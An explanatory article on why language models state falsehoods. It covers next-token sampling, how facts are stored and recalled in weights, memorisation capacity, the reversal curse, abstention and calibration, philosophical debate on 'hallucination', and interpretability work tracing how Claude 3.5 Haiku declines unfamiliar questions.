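# Why language models produce false statements, and whether a system that answers from learned memory must be wrong

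## What does it mean for a language model to answer from memory?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes it as a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. The program can produce a reply of any length by picking a word, adding it to the text and running again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on large language models.

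Many chatbots can search the web before they reply. Without search or documents, a model relies only on the numbers set during its training, and people loosely call this answering from memory. These answers are often right, but the false ones read just as smoothly. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations and disagree about whether better engineering could ever eliminate them.

### One question, from prompt to answer

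"When was this person born?" is a good question for tracing how a language model answers from memory, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning one that does not follow from other facts. A reader can work out a missing comma from the rest of the sentence, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from the stranger's name.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked the model for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

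Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short pieces of text. The network then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If someone asks for Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears on many web pages, nearly all the probability for the day may be on 14, while for a little-known person it may be spread over all thirty-one days.

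According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the program computes the probabilities of the next token from all the text so far, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it draws 15. It adds 15 to the text and runs the network again, and this time it draws June. The program never compares 15 June with a record of anyone's birth. The random draw, called sampling, also explains how one model could give three dates in reply to one question.

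Engineers can make the draw more or less adventurous. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides show the options on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, continues with the capital of France. Drawing from the whole distribution can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". A compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the likeliest tokens that together hold (say) 90% of the probability, and gives a remark about architecture. A further setting, the temperature T, reshapes the probabilities themselves:

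P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

Here s(w) is the network's raw score for token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% when T is 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% when T is 0.5. None of these settings adds information about the person. DeepSeek-V3 would probably have given the same date three times with greedy decoding, and that date could have been just as wrong.

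The scores come from the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous body of text. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. A sentence about someone's birthday affects the model only through these shifts. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents an open model with 16 billion weights and 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining text, or about 440 tokens for each weight, so the weights could not hold a word-for-word copy of the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text also has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the network is trained only on examples of fluent language.

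Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. It may follow a question about a birthday with five more questions, as a quiz page would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a common recipe: the model trains on example answers, people rank alternative answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards answers that score well. Post-training also changes how likely the model is to give a reply such as "I don't know". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, lists reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the model has to use them to answer any later question about a birthday.

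### Memory, a database and an open page

A reply that uses the weights alone is usually called a closed-book answer. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), which tested models on general-knowledge questions without giving them an article or search engine. That paper described the model as looking up information in its parameters, which is convenient shorthand but misleading about how the model works.

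If a database of birthdays has no row that matches a query, it returns "no record". A language model has no equivalent of this empty result. The probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens always add up to 100%, so it always produces some token. It can produce the words "I don't know", but they are just another string of tokens with its own probability, like each of the 365 possible dates.

*PhantomBench* (2026) shows how answering from memory differs from looking up a record by asking models about terms and entities that do not exist. Across the main models in the test, the hallucination rate was 33.4% when the question asked what the thing meant and 16.2% when it asked whether the thing existed. A database would return "no record" for either question. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, neither of which is a recent system. Models that often declined to describe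 imaginary things also tended to decline more often on real ones, so they were not simply better at spotting fakes.

Answering from memory also differs from reading a document, where the answer is in the prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested both with nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text can be inspected. Each model answered questions closed-book, and then with a passage from its own pretraining data that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply for every model with the passage, though the relative gain was smaller on average for larger models. Since the passage was already in the training data, the gain shows that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

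### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, or invented answer, is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. The word has had other meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the sentence under translation. It later spread to summaries that went beyond their source, and then to factual error in general. (Some writers stretch it over everything a model outputs, true or false.)

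Liu and colleagues illustrate the confusion with a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who tests general knowledge would not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what counts as the truth, what information the model is given, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. For the closed-book birthday question, the truth is the actual date, the model is given only the question, and the actual date takes precedence over whatever the weights produce.

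*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and someone asks it after the 2024 Paris games where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is false but agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. The paper makes this distinction because the remedies differ. Abstaining can stop a model from inventing things, while correcting outdated knowledge requires new information. But the definition is hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, whereas anyone with a reference book can check whether a claim is true. Defining hallucination as falsehood is therefore more usable for judging closed-book answers, though it also covers outdated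 answers as well as invented ones.

An error of memory should be distinguished from three other things. The first is contradicting a supplied text. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" has failed to report the document's claim, yet its answer is true. This is a reading error, and it can occur even when the model's memory is accurate.

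Errors of calculation also have a different source. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The network receives the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, so it never processes the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues cover both miscounts and false birthdays with one general theory of error. That makes sense for their mathematics, but intermediate steps can fix a miscount and cannot supply a birthday that the training data never contained.

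A novelist who asks a model for a fictional character's date of birth wants an invented one, and the reply doesn't present it as fact. *HAD* (2025), which classifies types of hallucination, explicitly excludes creative writing from its category of fabrication.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The three birthdays a model gave for Kalai fit this definition. A popular misconception that a model learned in training and repeats every time does not, so repeating the question would expose the guessed birthday but not the misconception.

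### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to commit to an answer, usually by outputting "I don't know". A model's ability to abstain at the right moments depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts at that level are calibrated.

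Suppose a calibrated model is asked 200 questions about birthdays. It gives its best date a probability of 90% on 100 of them and 30% on the other 100. If it answers every question, it gets 90 + 30 = 120 right and 80 wrong, an error rate of 40%. If it abstains whenever the probability is below 50%, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong and leaves 100 unanswered. Errors then fall to 5% of all questions, or 10% of the answers it gives, but correct answers also fall, from 60% to 45% of all questions.

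A calibrated model can still produce false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday could spread its probability evenly over 365 dates and be perfectly calibrated, since the probability it gave each date would match how often that date is correct. If the program then had to draw a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader would see the date without the model's uncertainty about it.

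Published results show the same trade-off between abstaining and answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Measured by accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, but it gave almost three times as many false answers. The newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered, so abstaining removed many errors but did not make its remaining answers dependable.

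### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Many writers have called hallucinations inevitable. This could be any of four different claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest claim is that a model will make at least one error somewhere. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes in one sentence that a model that gives every string of text some positive probability must give some to false strings. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, uses logic to reach a similar conclusion. In a rich enough formal domain, a program that has to answer yes or no to every question must answer some wrongly. Imamura adds that such a theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems err. A system that gave one false birthday in a billion answers would satisfy the theorem, though hardly any user would notice the error.

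A claim that errors occur at a steady, predictable rate is much stronger. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Because this prediction includes a number, an experiment could contradict it.

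"Inevitable" may also describe errors in base models only. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, which brings errors, but that post-training can break this connection. On this view, a wrong birthday from a base model is statistically expected, but developers could in principle correct the same error in a finished chatbot. OpenAI denies outright that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain.

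The strongest claim is that any useful system must hallucinate. Without the word "useful", the claim is false, and the 2025 paper gives a counterexample: a program with a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is correct, the program never states a falsehood, but it couldn't replace a chatbot. The dispute is therefore about coverage, meaning how many of people's actual questions a system must answer to count as useful. Imamura proves that in certain formal domains no program can both be free of error and answer every question in a required set. His theorem does not settle whether anything comparable holds for birthdays, book titles and court cases. The following sections test each of the four claims.

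## How does a fact get into a model's weights, and how is it lost?

A model can give a wrong birthday for several reasons. Its training text may never have mentioned the person, or may have given the date only once among trillions of tokens. The date may also be in the weights, but the model fails to recall it when asked the question in a particular way. The wrong date looks the same to the reader in each case, but the cause affects whether the error was inevitable, because better engineering may recover a date that is already in the weights. To separate these cases, researchers have switched off parts of networks during recall, counted how often facts occur in training text, and trained small models on invented people.

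### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The network first converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds two updates to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. For the token at position i, layer ℓ computes:

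x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x is the vector, a is the attention update and m is the MLP update. After the final layer, the network computes the probabilities of the next token from the vector of the last token in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Researchers call Beats Music the subject, ownership the relation and Apple the attribute. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced prompts like this through GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. For each model, they chose about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, then disabled parts of the network to see which ones the answer depended on.

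Recall took three steps. In the first, MLPs in the early layers added information about the subject to the vector of its last token, here "Music". Converting the vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens partway through the computation revealed this information. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 included Marvel, Avenger, Stark and armor. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

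Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, "by". Attention in the upper layers then uses that information to extract one attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so much of the selection happens during this extraction step.

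Researchers agree less about where the facts are. Kevin Meng and colleagues located them mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers, but Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs and upper attention layers hold them too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but reports that attention matters more in Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Geva and colleagues also cite evidence that editing weights in one place can change a fact that tracing methods locate somewhere else. A fact therefore seems to have no single location. The weights that hold it also hold other facts. In GPT-2, some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) encoded hundreds of subject-attribute pairs.

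### How often a model has to see a fact

A model is much more likely to answer correctly when many training documents cover the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this on models with public training text. For each question in large trivia sets, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate true exposure, because only 33% of the 300 sampled documents that the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

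Two checks suggest that models do worse on rare facts partly because they saw fewer relevant documents in training, not simply because the questions are harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped most on questions that had many relevant documents in the first run. The second run was 30% shorter, which explains a little of the drop.

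Collecting more web text would probably not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that the number of documents relevant to each question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between datasets, so a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others. Extrapolating from BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts.

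### How much the weights can hold

It is hard to measure how much a model has learned from web text, because nobody can list every fact in the text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on descriptions of invented people. A program randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the working city. The researchers measured stored knowledge in bits, where one bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. There are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. Specifying all of one person's attributes takes about 47 bits.

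GPT-2-style models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At those rates, one person's attributes take up the capacity of about 23 weights with 1,000 appearances and 47 with 100. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

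The main experiments used text containing only biographies. Adding seven tokens of junk for every useful token cut the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in the clean run at 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Rare facts on the open web are therefore harder to learn, both because they get few exposures and because they are mixed with a lot of junk. A birthday that appears only once gets far fewer exposures than these experiments tested, and a separate statistical bound covers that case.

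Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw capacity with random strings. Since random strings contain no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers defined memorisation as the information in the data minus the information still missing once the model is available:

mem(X, M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

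As the training dataset grew, the amount the model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. On real text, once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about particular passages and learned more general patterns.

Other estimates differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method with random labels and gets about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats Morris and colleagues' number as a refinement of Allen-Zhu and Li's and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can extract from English sentences, while Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retains about random strings, so both numbers could be right. *Incompressible Knowledge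 Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all of Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, in 100 passes. That is over a hundred times the size of Allen-Zhu and Li's 7-billion-weight model, although the two estimates concern different collections of facts.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Instella-MoE could hold less than a hundredth of a bit for each token of its training text, so it can't keep most of the details. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, in an idealised setting, the best use of limited memory produces some confident errors.

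### How facts arrive, and how later training erases them

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with about 44 million weights as it trained on similar invented biographies. They tested it on each person using sentence patterns it had not seen for that person. This matters because a model can memorise the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without being able to use the fact in any other wording. Citing earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, they say that varying the training text enough is crucial for learning the fact itself.

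Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned overall statistics, such as which cities were common birthplaces, without linking any city to a person. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal guesser who knows nothing about individuals. It began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, which lasted longer almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

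To find out what was happening during the plateau, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns at various points and imposed them on a new model trained from scratch. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. The network apparently has to build a route from the name to the attribute, similar to the one Geva and colleagues traced, before it can store facts efficiently. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the final model does not retain facts from text it processed before the plateau ended.

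The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training first on a small group and later on everyone equally worked better than using a fixed mixture.

As soon as the model began to learn about the people in its data, it also began to give confident but wrong attributes for people who were not in the data. Its confidence was still lower, on average, for these people than for those in the data.

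The same experiments show how a model can lose facts. When the researchers trained the finished model on a new set of people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention forgot in the same way, so new facts probably overwrite old ones in the MLPs. A small model trained only on biographies may forget more easily than a commercial one, but the result is still one reason developers can't simply add this month's facts to a finished model with a little extra training.

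### Facts that the weights hold but the model does not produce

The nanochat models failed to produce some facts in their training data. The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated with made-up celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), one set of training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another set, about different people, always put the description first. After training on such sentences, a model prompted with the second half of one was no more likely to produce the first half than random words.

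The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns to predict text from left to right, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps. On one reversal task GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reported large gains on reversal tasks. They argue that the curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

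Forgotten directions are one kind of inaccessible knowledge, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for other kinds in *Inside-Out*. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and calculated how often the correct answer scored higher. One kind of score used only the model's output probabilities. The other came from a simple classifier trained on separate questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal vectors.

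The classifier ranked answers better than the output-based scores did for every model and type of question. Its average advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the samples by hand, and in 9% of all questions the classifier ranked this answer, which the model had never produced, above every wrong one.

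This is good evidence that the internal vectors contain information that the output does not reflect. But the classifier is an extra component trained on labelled answers, and the model may have no way to use what the classifier finds. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

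*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested much larger models without access to their internals. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each one, gave 13 models the source article up to the point where the answer appeared. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning present in the weights, if the model usually gave the right answer when continuing the text or when asked a question after it. They then asked four ordinary questions without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse, and counted the fact as known only if the model usually got all four right.

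The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they didn't write out intermediate steps. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the weights fell from 85% in the 1-billion-weight version to 23% in the 27-billion-weight version, while recall failures became a larger part of the remaining errors.

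Rarity also affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation to a quadrillion weights therefore looks too pessimistic for facts of this kind. But even a little-visited Wikipedia page is a prominent source, so these numbers are weak evidence about facts such as a private person's birthday.

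The test for whether a fact is encoded is also easier than the test for whether it is known. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks with about a hundred words of context, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. Part of the gap between encoded and known facts must come from this difference. The context might also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. It is harder to attribute the large difference between popular and unpopular pages to the tests, which were the same for both groups.

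Calderon and colleagues also reconsider the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The researchers conclude that models learn the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question displays the missing name, so the model can start from the name and check the fact in the direction it learned. Under either explanation, the weights contain enough information to answer the reversed question.

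When models trained to reason in steps wrote out those steps before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so the extra text probably helped the models reach stored facts. *Thinking to recall* (2026), concurrent work that Calderon and colleagues cite, attributes the effect partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that prime the right one. Even so, the strongest models failed on 11–12% of the facts.

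### Six ways to arrive at a false answer

Researchers can use these findings to distinguish types of failure that a simple score would combine. A wrong answer can involve more than one type.

- The training text never contained the fact. An example is the birthday of a private person whose date of birth appears on no web page.

- The fact appeared too rarely. Thousands of documents connect Dante with Florence, but perhaps ten connect a minor poet with a birthplace. At about that level BLOOM-176B answered only a quarter of trivia questions correctly.

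- The weights hold the fact, but the question does not bring it out. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fails when someone asks which band played its first gig there.

- A similar fact takes its place. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The classifier nevertheless ranked "Volvo Buses" first, so this was a recall failure as well.

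- The fact has changed since training, as with the model that names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics after the 2024 games in Paris. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, list knowledge that changes over time among the persistent weaknesses of language models.

- The model learned correctly from false text. Many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model can reproduce this claim as faithfully as any true one. Lin, Hilton and Evans created an early test of such errors, TruthfulQA, in 2021 to measure how models mimic human falsehoods. More exposure and better recall can make this kind of error more frequent, so developers have to correct the training text or change the model's answers in post-training.

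## Are true and false answers produced by the same process?

A language model learns the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains in the same way it learns true facts. When it invents a stranger's birthday, it has no learned answer to recall. It produces both answers one token at a time, as it does true ones, and some writers conclude that its true and false answers differ only in whether they match the world. If so, developers can't use anything inside the network to stop the false answers. But if the network computes something different when it lacks a fact, developers could use that difference in post-training to make the model abstain.

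### "Hallucination is all LLMs do"

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do" (quoted in Willison 2023). He called the models dream machines. In his account, a prompt starts a dream based on the model's hazy recollection of its training documents, and the result is usually useful. People call it a hallucination only when it is false, although the model is working as it always does.

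This accurately describes how the program picks its words, since it never checks them against a record. But if "hallucination" covers all output, people need another word for false output. Karpathy kept the ordinary meaning when he discussed products. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he accepted that hallucinations can be a problem when people use models as assistants, and he saw ways to make assistants more accurate. His remark is therefore compatible with an assistant that rarely states falsehoods.

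Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow made a more detailed case in 2024, starting from Harry Frankfurt's essay on bullshit. Frankfurt described bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a student who bluffs through a seminar does not. The philosophers argue that Frankfurt's word fits language models because designers build them to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. They reject "lying" because a liar believes the statement is false and wants the listener to believe it. They also reject "hallucinating" in its ordinary sense, since models perceive nothing that they could misperceive.

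"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. It argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and perhaps the hard kind if its design counts as giving it intentions. The paper also warns that the word "hallucination" suggests the model has lost touch with reality and that connecting it to a database would cure it. But the model would still write both its query and its report of the result word by word, as it writes everything else.

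*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that a language model is not one. The soft version of the concept partly avoids this objection, because something with no attitudes is indifferent to truth. But a pocket calculator is indifferent to truth in the same way, and its sums are still right, so this kind of indifference does not predict how often a system will be wrong. The error rate depends on whether the system's statements vary with the facts, and they can do so even if the system has no concern for truth.

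Training gives some reason to expect such a link. Much of the text comes from people who were trying to get things right, so a network has to learn many of the facts they reported to predict their words well. Developers can then reward correct answers directly in post-training. The Glasgow argument fits this stage less well than it fits pretraining. There is also evidence that models represent truth internally. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a philosophy preprint by Kelly, cites findings that models' internal vectors reflect whether a factual claim is true or false, and that researchers can change a model's behaviour by altering this part of the vectors. Such a representation could still be wrong about a myth that most of the training text treats as true.

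### What the comparison with human memory can show

People also produce true and false memories by one process. Psychologists describe memory as reconstructive, meaning that people remember an event by rebuilding it from fragments and general expectations. In one type of experiment, volunteers study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later remember "sleep", which was not on the list. The associations that help them recall the real words also produce the false one.

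Neurologists use "confabulation" for a more extreme case, in which a patient, often with brain damage, sincerely describes events that never happened. (The technical use of the term for a model's arbitrary errors is different.) Such cases don't show that all human memory is confabulation. How much we should trust a memory depends on how often memories of that kind are right, and we can judge a language model's answers the same way.

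In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that people say false things for reasons that do not apply to language models, including lies, drugs and mental disorders. He argues that models' errors come from a different process, partly because models do not know the difference between truth and falsehood. The internal representations that Kelly describes are evidence against the strongest version of that claim.

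The writer Robin Sloan (2025), in *knowledge and memory*, points to a more specific difference. Claude had given him nonexistent methods (named operations) in the programming language Ruby. Sloan asked himself why he had not made the same guesses, and found that he had no memory of ever learning those methods. He could not say when he had learned most of the methods he did know, yet he seemed to retain some trace of having learned each one. The volunteers who remember "sleep" show that people can be wrong about this too. Still, Sloan's observation suggests that researchers can look in a network for a signal of whether it has learned about a particular thing.

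### The same procedure with a different computation

In one sense, true and false answers come from the same process, because a language model generates every answer with the same weights and the same next-token procedure. This is true by design, so it doesn't need experimental evidence.

A language model's internal computation can differ from one answer to another. The vectors in each layer depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so different questions can activate different parts of the network. For example, the recall process that Geva and colleagues traced in GPT-2 can retrieve an attribute only if the weights link it to the subject. When that link is missing, some other computation has to determine the next token.

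Even if recalling and guessing are different computations, they do not line up exactly with true and false answers:

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls something it learned | Einstein's birthday is 14 March | Humans use only a tenth of their brains |
| The model guesses | A stranger's birthday, right by luck | Kalai's birthday is 3 July |

Most of the experiments compare things a model has learned with things it has not, so they address the difference between the two rows. A network could distinguish perfectly between recall and guessing and still repeat the myth about the brain.

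### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced what happens inside one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it does or does not recognise a name. They tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a recognisable topic, such as sport or unfamiliar names. Using a method described in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced the network's MLP layers with a more readable component trained to imitate them. In this "replacement model" they could follow how each feature raised or lowered the activity of others and, eventually, the probability of the next token. Because the replacement only approximates the original, they tested their conclusions by changing the strength of features and checking how the output changed.

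The main comparison was between Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered "Basketball". When they gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked about Batkin in the format of a conversation with an assistant, Claude apologised and said it could not find a definite record of a sports figure with that name.

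In the conversation format, the pathway to this apology was active by default. Features that respond to the format activated a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features for unfamiliar names, which seemed to become active whenever any name appeared, strengthened this group's activity. Features related to sport made Claude more likely to name a sport, but for Batkin their effect was weaker than that of the "can't answer" group.

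Jordan's name activated additional features for familiar people and answerable questions, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The word "sport" made the model more likely to name some sport, as it had for Batkin, but Jordan's name also made basketball in particular more likely. Recalling an answer therefore uses some of the same computation as guessing, plus a part that guessing lacks.

To test whether the features caused this behaviour, the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features on the Batkin question. Claude then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". The features therefore influence whether the model commits to an answer. But other parts of the network must also be involved. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline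 the Jordan question, and the researchers generally had to change features by far more than their normal activity to get interesting effects.

The same mechanism helps explain a real error. The researchers asked Claude for a paper by Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude said it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated several of the familiar-name features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and these suppressed the default apology. Claude declined to answer when the researchers weakened these features enough.

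Claude gave a false answer because the name was familiar, even though the fact was missing. This may be one reason models guess more about obscure real things than invented ones. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. It may simply estimate, from the name alone, whether the model is likely to have an answer.

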